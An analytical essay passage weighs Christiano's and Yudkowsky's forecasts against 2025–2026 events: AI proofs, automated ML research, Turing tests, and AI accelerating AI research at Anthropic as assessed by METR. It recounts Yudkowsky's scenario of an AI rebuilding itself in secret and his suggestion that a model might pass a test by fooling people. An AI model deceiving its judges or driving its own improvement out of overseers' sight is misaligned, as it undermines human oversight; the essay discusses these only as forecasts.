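In under four and a half years, AI went from the level of a reluctant student to one of the most famous open problems. Go programs took about eight years to get from 1 dan to beating Lee Sedol, by Christiano's figures. Chess took about thirty, from 1967, when a program first entered human tournaments, to Deep Blue's win in 1997. The times have shortened, as Yudkowsky predicted.

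The comparison is rough because chess and Go have ratings while research mathematics has no agreed scale, and because someone could choose different starting points. A famous proof doesn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at everything they do, including choosing which problems are worth working on. But AI also had success beyond the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic said its model had found the central algorithm without human input.

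Models are also getting faster at such work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that two months later the company said Fable 5.2 had produced one in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task tested sustained, careful work more than invention.

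This evidence doesn't distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's as clearly as it might. Christiano also expected AI to take years rather than decades to go from the level of an ordinary pupil to that of an Olympiad medallist, and it took about three years. His low forecast for an IMO gold does show that he expected slower progress in mathematics in particular. He didn't publish a forecast for the step from Olympiad problems to research, which took only sixteen months.

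### Events that were supposed to come late

Christiano said that "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input" shouldn't appear before world output had doubled over a four-year period. A modest version existed by 2025. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the papers. People chose the general topic and picked three papers to submit to a workshop at a leading conference. One, which reported a negative result, passed peer review.

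That experiment was small, as was much of the machine learning of 2020. But training GPT-3 was also a 2020 experiment, and it would be premature to call the condition fully met before AI has managed something of that size. Even so, the forecast already looked doubtful by the end of 2025.

Christiano did allow for such events at the beginning of the four-year doubling. If the four years began in January 2025 and the first two brought ordinary growth, the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028 to double on time. A later starting date would require less growth per year, but the Sakana paper would then have appeared before the doubling began.

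Both men expected AI to pass the full Turing test very late, Christiano after the four-year doubling and Yudkowsky at the end of the world. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cotra pointed out that chatbots could already fool some people for a few minutes, so Christiano specified a judge about two standard deviations above average at the task, or roughly in the top 2% of people. The judge would get several rounds to learn how to tell the AI from a fairly smart human.

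Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. The judges were students and paid online participants, and each conversation lasted five minutes. This test was far easier than Christiano's version, and no published test seems to have met his conditions. The event hasn't clearly occurred, though perhaps only because few people have tested for it.

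Christiano also suggested a weaker test, in which somebody questions the AI for an hour only to judge whether it is as smart as a person. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-6 or a similar model might pass, but "by fooling the humans more than by being smart". OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 in 2026, by which time models were proving new theorems, which is hard to explain as fooling people. Here Yudkowsky underestimated how far this family of systems would get before anything dramatic happened to the world.

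### AI at work on AI

The most important technical question is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the opening log, Yudkowsky sketched one way this could go, stressing that it was only one possibility among many. DeepMind would use an AI internally on a dozen experiments, tentatively having it help build smaller AIs. The next generation would rebuild itself, and the excited researchers would give it ten times as much computing power while they debated whether to tell a single outsider and decided not to.

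Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. Even a rise this steep could reflect smooth improvement in reliability, because managers may hand over a whole class of tasks at once when a model becomes reliable enough.

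On secrecy, events have differed at least partly from the story. Anthropic published the measurements and let METR examine internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

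Readers can partly check the estimate against public scores. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 index points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by about 24 a year until Fable 5.2, nearly double the earlier rate. This doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because METR used Anthropic's version of the same index, as Globaia notes. Part of the later gain was catching up, since Anthropic's best model was three points behind OpenAI's in autumn 2025. OpenAI's rate rose less, from about 15 points a year to about 21.

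This is recognisably the process Christiano described, in which AI doubles the speed of research before it takes research over, but the numbers don't fit neatly. If AI did 26% of the work, humans did the rest, and the two kinds of effort added up, research would go about 1.35 times as fast as with humans alone. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. The gap may mean that AI also helps a great deal with work it doesn't lead, or that progress on well-specified tasks overstates progress in research generally.

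Google DeepMind's statements make it harder still to generalise, because they are difficult to reconcile. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker idea than foom. Something may have changed within weeks, or he may have been speaking loosely. The October findings do show that the share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research goes.

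Globaia reports that METR expected no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following twelve months, and considered the risk of even faster progress significant. METR had changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the assessment. If the pace does keep increasing, economic impact will again be relevant evidence, because Christiano had named "giant google-automating-google projects without big external economic impacts" as a sign that he was living in the world Yudkowsky described.

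Anthropic's work comes close to such a project. The warning sign is only partly present. AI companies have large and fast-growing revenues, but world growth is still about 3%. Christiano had expected computing to reach 10–20% of the world economy by the time AI took over its own improvement, but in 2026 all investment by the four largest spenders came to about 0.6% of world output. If AI takes over most of AI research while the industry is anywhere near that size, capabilities will have advanced smoothly without causing the years of economic upheaval that he expected to come first.
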